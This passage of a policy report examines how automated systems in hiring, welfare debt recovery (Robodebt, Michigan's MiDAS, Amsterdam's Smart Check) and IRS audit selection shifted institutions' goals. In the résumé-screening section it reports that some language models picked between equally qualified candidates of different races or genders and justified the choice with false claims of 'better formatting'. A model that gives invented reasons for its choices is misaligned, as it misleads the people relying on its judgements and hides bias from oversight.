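| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |

Pooling results across jobs hides differences in opposite directions. If software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates could still be equal. American guidelines apply the rule job by job, so the separate figures are more relevant. They do not prove that any employer broke the law, and they leave out the roughly 60 percent of applicants who did not report their race.

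A legal threshold can also replace the concern behind it. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) summarises Elisabeth Kelan's interviews with 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers in several countries. Interviewees who raised the possibility of discrimination often went on to talk about audits, legal exposure, brand damage or human review. Their doubts rarely turned into opposition. Kelan calls this "techno-hesitation" and argues that it makes AI hiring look manageable while fairness questions remain open.

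The interviews record how people talked at a single point in time, so they cannot show that anyone used to think about fairness differently. People who work with AI hiring are also unlikely to reject it. Managing a legal risk can also benefit applicants, because an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to check each position as Bommasani and colleagues did.

Their study also found that 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so independent decisions would have shut out only about 3 percent of these people (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). This estimate is rough because rejection rates varied widely between positions, but the researchers accounted for that and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none.

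One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against the same person at one employer after another. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently.

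Repeated rejection is not necessarily a mistake, since accurate models for similar jobs would also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable everywhere by the vendor's own standard. But the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity, so even after four million applications, it remains unknown whether the people the models recommended were better at the work.

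### Language models that read résumés

Some employers give résumés to a general-purpose language model. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can recognise the better candidate. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. A screener that responds to qualifications should always choose the stronger résumé.

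When the candidates were one qualification apart, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87 to 93 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 chose correctly in 83 to 90 percent, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 50 to 59 percent. When the candidates were three qualifications apart, most models exceeded 95 percent. For eight of the nine models, more than 80 percent of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than choosing the weaker candidate if a person then reads both résumés. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was the exception and chose the weaker candidate in 65 percent of its errors. The models' accuracy fell by nine points on average on anonymised résumés from real people.

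The researchers also paired equally qualified candidates whose résumés indicated different races or genders. A valid screener should decline to choose between them, but most models picked one candidate in more than a tenth of cases. Some justified the choice by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was the same. When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

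A perfect score on this test would show only that a model can compare a résumé with an advertisement, and the qualifications listed in an advertisement are a proxy for being able to do the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems (Zhao and Wei, 2026), similarly warns that better predictions on a company's private records do not prove that the company hires better people or that those people do better work.

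### When managers did worse than a test

The managers whose judgement such tools replace do not always choose well either. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 300,000 hires at 15 companies that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a computerised test. Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates* explains that the test covered areas including technical skills and personality, and that the researchers compared how long people stayed in the job. According to HR Dive, testing increased the length of time people stayed by 15 percent, and results were much worse when managers overruled a low score.

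MultiCo's HR team could have used this finding to argue against its sales manager. Managers may know something a test misses, but in these companies any such knowledge did not lead to hires who stayed longer. However, managers may overrule a test most often when a post is hard to fill, and people tend to leave such posts sooner, which weakens the comparison. The workers the test favoured were also no more productive.

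Jabarian and Henkel avoid that weakness in *Voice AI in Firms* by randomly assigning 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. The interviews followed an initial screening. Human recruiters then judged every interview together with a standardised test and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, and the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions took part, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

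The AI interviews did better, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) gives increases of 12 percent in job offers, 18 percent in job starts and 17 percent in retention after 30 days. These figures count all applicants, including those who never got an offer, which implies that the share of starters who stayed hardly changed (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99).

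The AI interviews therefore led recruiters to hire more people, who stayed at about the same rate as other hires. This is a gain, because a firm that had only lowered its standards would expect more early departures. Empiricrafting's discussion of the experiment, *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, notes that dismissals did not differ significantly either. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews and that recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review the results.

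### Whether offers and retention are what employers want

PSG finds workers for other companies, so an offer is close to what it sells. The company that employs the worker wants someone who answers customers' questions well, and an offer is only a step towards that. Retention is closer to what that company wants, since it loses what it spent on recruiting and training people when they leave within weeks. But how long people stay also depends on pay and on what other jobs they can get. An employer that selects for long tenure may end up with people who have few alternatives, which would fit the finding that tested workers stayed longer but were no more productive.

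Some companies choose a target even earlier in the process. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that trained an algorithm to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews and, in an experiment, had it overrule experienced screeners at random. An algorithm with this target can learn to favour whatever the interviewers like, which might include an outgoing manner. In Cowgill's theoretical model, human screeners are inconsistent as well as biased, so they sometimes let through people they would normally reject, and an algorithm can learn from how those people do. Cowgill expects this to reduce bias but seldom to remove it.

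Retention is thus a reasonable proxy for the quality of hires at a call centre, but a poor one in a trainee programme meant to find future leaders. Either employer could check it against an audit measure, such as customer complaints or a blind review of each hire's work after a year.

### How much of the change came from the software

MultiCo's stated goal remained a diverse intake chosen without personal bias, but its goal in practice moved towards putting every candidate through the same procedure, even when a manager had better evidence about one of them. The match score encouraged this, but HR had started looking for new technology in spring 2017 as part of a company plan to digitise its work. The games also replaced earlier standardised online tests, such as one for logical reasoning. If MultiCo rejected applicants based on those tests, managers could already have lost promising interns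 that way. The games added a comparison with top performers, which let HR present the filter as better than managers at identifying talent.

HR had authority over recruitment and chose the fixed threshold deliberately, so much of the change was authorised. If there was any drift, it was in HR's view that consistency should outweigh direct evidence of good work. Nobody appears to have decided this. HR came to hold that view by defending the threshold against one complaint after another. Without a similar company that kept its old tests, we cannot tell whether HR would have reached the same view anyway.

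At PSG, the AI agent collected answers but recruiters still decided what a good answer was, so the experiment gives no evidence that the firm's goal changed. For the 156 employers that used pymetrics, even the earlier goal is unclear, because the records contain applicants' scores but not what each employer looked for before it bought the games.

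## Welfare: automated debt notices and fraud scores

A welfare agency's earlier goal is easier to establish than an employer's, because a statute usually sets out who should get how much. Australia's Social Security Act 1991 ties benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, so that help arrives when money is short. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used a method that ignored fortnightly earnings to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Its software did a division and some comparisons that officials had specified in advance, and it contained no learned model.

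A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times reprinted its overview in *Report* (2023).

### How averaging creates a debt

The Australian Taxation Office has a record of what each employer paid a person, but often only as a total for the tax year. Robodebt compared that total with the earnings the person had declared to the department. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

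In a simplified example, a student lives on benefits from July to December and works full-time from January to June. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | None claimed |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
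| Benefit due on the averaged figure | $50 | None claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | $0 |

The student earned $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. The student owes nothing, but the averaged figure produces a debt of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to $6,435, almost everything the student had received in benefits.

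The example assumes that the employer reported only the tax year. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would usually have averaged over those dates, and the debt would not have appeared. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford explained on Austaxpolicy that students were at particular risk because the academic year and the tax year cover different months.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same rules, someone on benefits all year who earns $200 every second fortnight should lose $50 of benefit in each fortnight they work. Their average earnings are $100 a fortnight, which would not reduce the benefit at all. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. The department had used it for decades, but rarely, and often when the recipient agreed that the figure was about right.

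### From checking debts to raising them

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of records was a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the files most likely to contain an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. They raised debts only after these checks.

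According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, the department had 260,000 matches for the 2013–14 tax year but only enough staff to review about 30,000. In April 2014 a director in the compliance branch asked colleagues why they needed to "seek additional verification" before using data from a trusted source. A paper from the branch had already outlined an alternative in which the department would tell people what the tax data showed and apply the data if they did nothing.

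This moved the burden of proof onto recipients. Officers had been able to compel employers to produce pay records. Recipients, who had no such power, now had to reconstruct their earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

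By January 2015 officials planned 866,857 reviews, which they expected to yield $1.2 billion, or about $1,400 each. According to the Royal Commission's overview, officers had probably already recovered most of the money in each year's worst 20,000 files. The rest were worth pursuing only if a review cost very little, so the savings estimate depended on officers not spending time telephoning employers.

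Officials had evidence that the debts would be wrong. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. That figure includes small differences as well as large ones, but another planning document, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission cites, recorded that averaging raised debts by 13 percent. The errors mattered to individual recipients, but a savings forecast depends only on the total, which the errors increased.

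A second warning came from a 2015 pilot, in which about 60 percent of people did not respond, far above the rate assumed in the budget. At that rate, the full scheme would give most of the people the department wrote to debts that were based on averaging and probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot results for the head of the department, but it did not reach her, though she may have heard the results orally, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

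The scheme also appeared to perform better when people did not reply. The department said that about 80 percent of its initial letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. That figure might have shown good targeting if officers had checked each case, but under Robodebt it could include a person who had moved house and never saw the letter. If 60 percent of people did not reply, as in the pilot, and all of them received debts, the department would have reached 80 percent even if only half of those who replied owed money.

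*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, selected by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the finding that decision-makers measured success by "the numbers of reviews completed and the amount of savings achieved". False debts don't reduce either number, at least until somebody challenges them. Compliance officers warned their managers. A whistleblower said in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied.

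The department also had something close to an audit measure. People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members had no savings target to meet. The tribunal rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in many decisions, but the department kept using it.

### Who authorised the change

The government had openly chosen to recover more overpayments, and many voters presumably agreed. It also stopped finding out whether an overpayment existed, but it never openly made that choice. Nobody asked Parliament to replace the fortnightly test, which only Parliament could do.

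Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised in late 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income might not comply with it. A brief to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal it received the following month, which did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed".

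The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading social services staff while they prepared that proposal. It made the same finding against a second official for misleading the Ombudsman, who investigated complaints in 2017 and declared the scheme consistent with the law. The Commission concluded that the other four people referred to it had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

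Robodebt therefore fits the definition of goal drift, since nobody with authority over the fortnightly test decided to abandon it. But several officials knew what was changing, and some of them hid it, so this was not the slow, unnoticed kind of drift. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and that departments document the assumptions behind promised savings. The government has since implemented the commission's recommendations on the budget process.

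### What the scheme cost

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and two months later the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Justice Beach (2026) writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, then repaid the money and cancelled the debts.

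A class action brought a further $112 million in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. There are about 125,000 registered claimants, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After the litigation funder takes its $35 million, an average of roughly $3,500 is left for each claimant. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the scheme had pursued.

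The scheme also failed to save money, the goal that had displaced accurate payment. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, implementing, running and winding back the scheme cost an estimated $971 million, according to the Royal Commission's report, which a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

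### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made a similar mistake two years earlier, but with a more serious accusation. Its computer system, MiDAS, decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS made these decisions without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, and reopened cases dating back to 2007.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud findings between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent of those were wrong. The agency has acknowledged that the system falsely accused about 20,000 people.

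The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Staff involvement seems to have prevented many errors, although the findings made with and without it may have concerned different kinds of cases.

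Averaging was again the main fault, since in 72 percent of those reversals the agency had spread a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, the $6,500 looks like $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim. Such an average is weak evidence even of an overpayment, and it cannot show the intent that fraud also requires.

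The reversal rate is not exactly an error rate, however, because some of the people cleared may have owed money. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many did not. The burden of proof now favoured the claimant, as it should have from the start.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud, a step the agency had previously handed to software. The agency had to find staff for these reviews. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and paid a settlement in 2022. The agency later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

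### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a machine-learning model, Smart Check, before relying on it. The model scored new applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Because this happened before the city paid anyone, a mistake would lead to an unnecessary investigation rather than a demand to repay benefits from years earlier.

The Dutch government's public algorithm register describes a model that used 15 data points to predict whether an application called for further investigation. An employee checked each application it flagged. The model was trained on the city's past cases, which reflect whom investigators chose to look at and what they found. Those records contain much less about applicants whom nobody investigated, so any habit in how investigators chose cases could carry over into the scores.

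The newspaper Trouw reported, in an account the Pulitzer Center published in English, that the city's stated aim was to keep vulnerable people out of trouble and treat applicants fairly, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. According to the register, the city would decide after the pilot "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens".

The developers tested the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. They also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents welfare recipients. It objected to the use of personal data and identified variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot began in 2023. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city informally, was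 shocked that it planned to score every applicant in the first place.

Accounts of the pilot differ. The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes the end of the project to the city council, whose concerns resembled those of the Participatieraad. The journalists' investigation treats the project as a failure that shows how hard it is to build a fair algorithm. The developers had used old cases to correct the model's tendency to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, but when the pilot applied the model to new applicants, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

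Whichever account is fairer, good results on the metrics did not oblige the city to continue. It had left that decision to elected politicians, who could consider things the developers had not measured. In Australia, by contrast, the department went ahead even though most people in its pilot had not replied.

Amsterdam also had strong reasons to be careful. In February 2020, a Dutch court had stopped SyRI, a national welfare fraud detection system, because it violated the right to private life (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*). In the childcare benefits scandal, a self-learning risk model had helped push families into debt and eviction. Amnesty International found that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more and more often as it adapted to its own results without meaningful human oversight. Another scandal would have damaged the city's politicians, so they may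 have been cautious as much because of this history as because of the evaluation.

Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Neither could therefore have made the comparison Amsterdam did. Amsterdam's decision left the selection to its caseworkers, but it does not prove that they choose more fairly than the model did.

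### Whether the savings came before the software

One objection to blaming the tools is that politicians wanted to cut welfare spending anyway and merely used software to do it. The Robodebt documents allow a fairly precise test of this objection.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | A government takes office with budget control second on its list of priorities |
| January–April 2014 | Compliance staff propose applying tax data without further checks |
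| July 2014 | The social services minister proposes a government-wide strategy for recovering debts |
| November 2014 | A compliance manager estimates savings approaching $1 billion over four years |
| 23 December 2014 | Scott Morrison becomes social services minister, and a week later asks for options to protect the "integrity" of welfare |
| January 2015 | Officials offer the averaging proposal, now worth $1.2 billion |
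| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves it |
| July 2015 | Staff begin averaging on a large scale by hand |
| July–September 2016 | The online system opens, first to a limited group |

The demand for savings was in the governing party's manifesto before the compliance branch wrote anything, and the branch was already under pressure to review more cases. But officials came up with the particular idea almost a year before Morrison took over the portfolio, and they had it ready when he asked for options. Their idea is a good example of Cohen, March and Olsen's solution in search of a problem.

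The software was only part of the problem. The unlawful debts came from treating a failure to respond as proof of a debt, a rule that people could apply as well as a computer could. From July 2015, for a year before the online system opened, staff applied averaged figures themselves whenever people did not respond. In early 2017, after an outcry, the government restored a manual step before the calculation, yet the scheme lasted until late 2019.

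Automation still mattered in two ways. Years of data-matching had produced a list of 866,857 discrepancies, which officials came to treat as a list of probable debts. Without that list, a minister looking for savings would have had no such figure to put in a budget. The promise of cheap online reviews also made it seem possible to work through the whole list, which would otherwise have taken about 29 years at 30,000 files a year. The online system worked so badly that the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff, but by then the expected savings were already in the budget.

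Without data-matching, the government would probably still have sought savings at recipients' expense, perhaps through lower payments or stricter conditions. Those changes would have needed a public decision, and in some cases a vote in Parliament. Data-matching gave the government a way to pursue the savings it already wanted that looked like routine administration.

The evidence for Michigan is thinner. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that the state's auditor had criticised the agency for missing overpayments and fraud, at a cost of $260 million. The agency was therefore under pressure to find more fraud at least two years before MiDAS, but the audit gave it no reason to stop having staff examine each accusation. That change came with MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan describes as designed to operate without human oversight.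 Without the agency's internal papers, it is hard to say whether managers chose full automation to produce more fraud findings or to clear their workload.

Amsterdam, by contrast, decided what it wanted for applicants before the pilot and judged the model afterwards. It also had no savings from Smart Check on the scale that Australia had already written into its budget, which must have made it easier to stop.

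## Tax audits: which returns get checked and why

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits returns to recover unpaid tax and deter evasion. Like the welfare agencies, it has far more files than its staff can read, and it audited only about one in 190 of the individual returns filed for 2014. It therefore has to predict which returns are wrong. It has used statistical models for this since the 1970s, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022). Auditors record what they find in dollars, which is closer to the agency's purpose than a hiring score or a count of completed reviews is to the purpose of the institution using it, but the agency still has to choose which unpaid tax to look for.

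### A letter or an examiner

The IRS also pays benefits, the largest of which is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) for people with low or moderate earnings. The credit is refundable, so the government pays the difference when the credit exceeds the tax a person owes. For 2014, a family with three children could receive up to $6,143. Each child generally had to be a relative who had lived with the claimant for more than half the year.

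The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail. It asks for proof and generally disallows the claim if none arrives by the deadline, so a missing reply is treated as an error, as it was under Robodebt. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the refund goes out, so the family waits for the money. In one study that Black and colleagues cite, up to 75 percent of EITC letter audits went against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or inadequate, or because the letter never arrived.

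Hidden business income is harder to find because an examiner may have to work through the accounts. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of examiners' time at $23 for most EITC returns and $370 for those with more than $25,000 in business receipts.

A programme called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. It combines fixed rules with risk scores and uses records such as birth certificates and custody decisions. No person reviews its selections. Its published purpose is to find people who do not qualify for the refundable credits they claim.

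### The racial gap in audits

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They had data on 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, and calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways.

One method splits each return between the groups, so a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This misses any gap between Black and non-Black people with the same names and neighbourhoods, so the estimate is too low. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It attributes to race the effects of anything else associated with those names and neighbourhoods, such as low income, so the estimate is too high. The researchers used North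 Carolina voter records, which list many voters' race, to check whether the two methods err in these directions.

The true figure should therefore lie between the two estimates. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but that explains only part of the gap, because the ratio was still 2.9 to 4.4 among EITC claimants alone. The gap also persisted among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

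### What the narrower target costs

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits in which the IRS had chosen returns at random and checked almost every line. Ordinary audits would not have been enough because, like Amsterdam's past welfare investigations, they cover only the cases that somebody chose to check.

The researchers trained two models of the same type on the EITC returns in this sample. One predicted overclaimed refundable credits, and the other predicted underreported tax from all sources. Each model then selected 1.45 percent of EITC returns, the same share the IRS audited. The amounts below are yearly national estimates.

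| | Target: overclaimed credits | Target: total underreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate for Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate for other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |
| Selected returns with any underreporting | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Selected returns with over $25,000 in business receipts | 2.8% | 92.7% |
| Underreported tax found | $2.30 billion | $4.11 billion |
| Cost of examiners' time | $13 million | $134 million |

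Audits chosen under the narrower target find $1.81 billion less tax a year than those chosen under the broader one, a drop of 44 percent. They save $121 million in examiners' time, so about $15 in tax is missed for each dollar saved, or about $6 if every audit takes as long as the thorough random ones. The narrower target has the higher average return, $177 per dollar spent compared with $31, so a manager who judged audits by that average would choose the target that brings in less money overall.

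A more accurate model would not solve this. The researchers calculated that even if the IRS knew in advance exactly who had overclaimed credits and by how much, it would find only $3.98 billion, slightly less than it would find using the imperfect model with the broader target.

The difference arises because people can't overclaim more than the maximum credit, but they can hide any amount of income. Some people earn far too much for the EITC but hide so much business income that they appear to qualify. The people who hide the most are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they can claim, probably in part because the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

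The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly how much each claimant had overclaimed in credits, it would audit 2.31 percent of Black claimants and 1.23 percent of others, a smaller difference than the model produced. The model's prediction errors therefore seem to add to the gap. One possible reason is that birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father.

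The IRS keeps its selection formulas confidential, so the credit model is only a stand-in for them. It is a fairly good one, since the IRS's actual audit rates were about 2.99 percent for Black claimants and 1.04 percent for others. The dollar amounts are what auditors would assess, before accounting for appeals and unpaid bills. The IRS could not switch targets quickly, because almost all the newly selected returns would need examiners who understand business accounts.

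### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

A model that looks for every kind of error can still have too narrow a target. Suppose the IRS can audit one of two returns. Return A has a 90 percent chance of a $1,000 error, and return B has a 40 percent chance of a $50,000 error. A model that predicts whether a return is wrong ranks A first, but one that predicts the dollar amount of the error ranks B first, because auditing B finds $20,000 on average (0.4 × $50,000) and auditing A finds $900 (0.9 × $1,000).

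A also looks better on the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that lead to no substantial change in the tax owed. Over many audits, the rate would be 10 percent for returns like A and 60 percent for returns like B. An agency that judged its auditors by this rate would discourage them from choosing B, which brings in 22 times as much as A.

Black and colleagues tested this choice on the random audits from 2010 to 2014, this time using returns at all income levels. Each model selected the same number of returns, about 1.1 million a year, and the researchers counted any error above $200 as a change. Linear discriminant analysis is an older, simpler method similar to the one the IRS has historically used. A random forest combines many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns.

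| Model | What it predicts | Underreported tax found | No-change rate | Audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether the return is wrong | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether the return is wrong | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | The amount of the error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Upgrading to a more powerful model while keeping the old target would have meant fewer audits ending with no change to the tax owed, but it would also have halved the money found. The new model selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers, although their errors were the largest, because errors on lower-income returns are easier to predict with confidence. Requiring the model to catch the same share of incorrect returns at every income level reduced the amount found further, to $0.69 billion. Changing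 the target brought in more money and shifted audits towards high earners.

The no-change rate still matters, because at 3.5 percent the IRS would audit about 39,000 people a year who had made no substantial error, and at 23.3 percent about 262,000. But the rate is a poor guide to how much money audits recover. The two EITC models would have had almost the same rate, 10.9 and 9.8 percent, although one found nearly twice as much money. Audits also deter evasion, which neither the rate nor the money found measures. If the IRS pursued only large errors, people might learn that small ones would go unchecked.

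Costs can reverse the ranking again. On a fixed dollar budget, the IRS gets more from auditing returns like A whenever an audit of B costs more than 22 times as much as an audit of A. The average costs for EITC returns differ by a factor of 16, so B would still be the better choice. But Black and colleagues found that audits of the highest earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they set a $125 million budget and selected returns by expected yield per dollar, almost all the audits fell on lower-income people, whichever model they used.

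This calculation probably overstates the case for letters. It combines the cost of ordinary audits, many of which are brief exchanges by post, with the yield of the thorough random audits. When Elzayn and colleagues also based the costs on hours from the random audits, EITC returns with substantial business income cost only about four times as much to audit as other EITC returns.

### Why the IRS concentrated on credits

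The IRS had practical reasons to audit EITC claimants. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* cites an IRS estimate that 42 to 49 percent of returns claiming the EITC do so incorrectly. It also cites a government estimate that an hour of auditing brings in about as much from EITC claimants as from people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million. This is presumably in part because the IRS can easily disallow a claim when the claimant doesn't respond to the audit.

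Staff cuts made audits by mail more attractive. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of examiners who audit by mail fell by 15 percent, while the number who audit in person fell by 25 to 40 percent. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million dropped from about 8 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2016.

Legal duties only partly explain which returns the IRS audits. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, so the IRS must conduct some random audits of EITC returns. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that the law does not dictate how many ordinary audits the IRS conducts, and that Congress does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors.

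### The 2023 promise and the staff cuts that followed

In May 2023, after an early version of the Elzayn study appeared, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the study's conclusion about Black taxpayers. He said the agency was considering choosing returns to audit based on "broader tax issues" instead of EITC overclaims.

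That September, the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce letter audits focused on the EITC and three other credits, but gave no number. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases. It did not commit to the broader target. It also reported using new AI tools to help identify 75 of the largest partnerships for examination. Software can therefore help the agency find complicated returns as well as simple ones, if it has people to examine them.

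The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that IRS examination and collection staff rose from 20,098 in 2023 to 27,217 in 2024, then fell to 17,517 by January 2026. About a third of revenue agents, who conduct audits, left within a year, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. The broader target is good at finding hidden income among small businesses and the self-employed, but the division that covers them started no new examinations from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026).

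Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audits can take years to bring in money, so much of the effect of starting fewer may not have appeared yet. However, Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, so it can rise even while audits decline.

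The head of the agency wants an "AI-first IRS", according to Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026). The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount has barely changed since it cut more than a quarter of its workforce. Its watchdog considers the headcount close to historical levels but notes that many experienced employees left (Heckman, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, 2026). Inexperienced staff can handle letters about children sooner than they can examine a business, so AI that saves staff time could lead to more letters unless managers decide otherwise. Because the selection formulas are confidential, outsiders cannot readily tell whether the target has changed.

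### How much the selection model changed the goal

The IRS's stated goal covers all unpaid tax, but its EITC audits mainly served the narrower goal of catching overclaimed credits. The software did not create that priority. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high EITC audit rate to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. In Black and colleagues' simulation, the older type of model directed audits mostly towards high earners, which suggests that the IRS's actual focus on low earners came from other policy choices.

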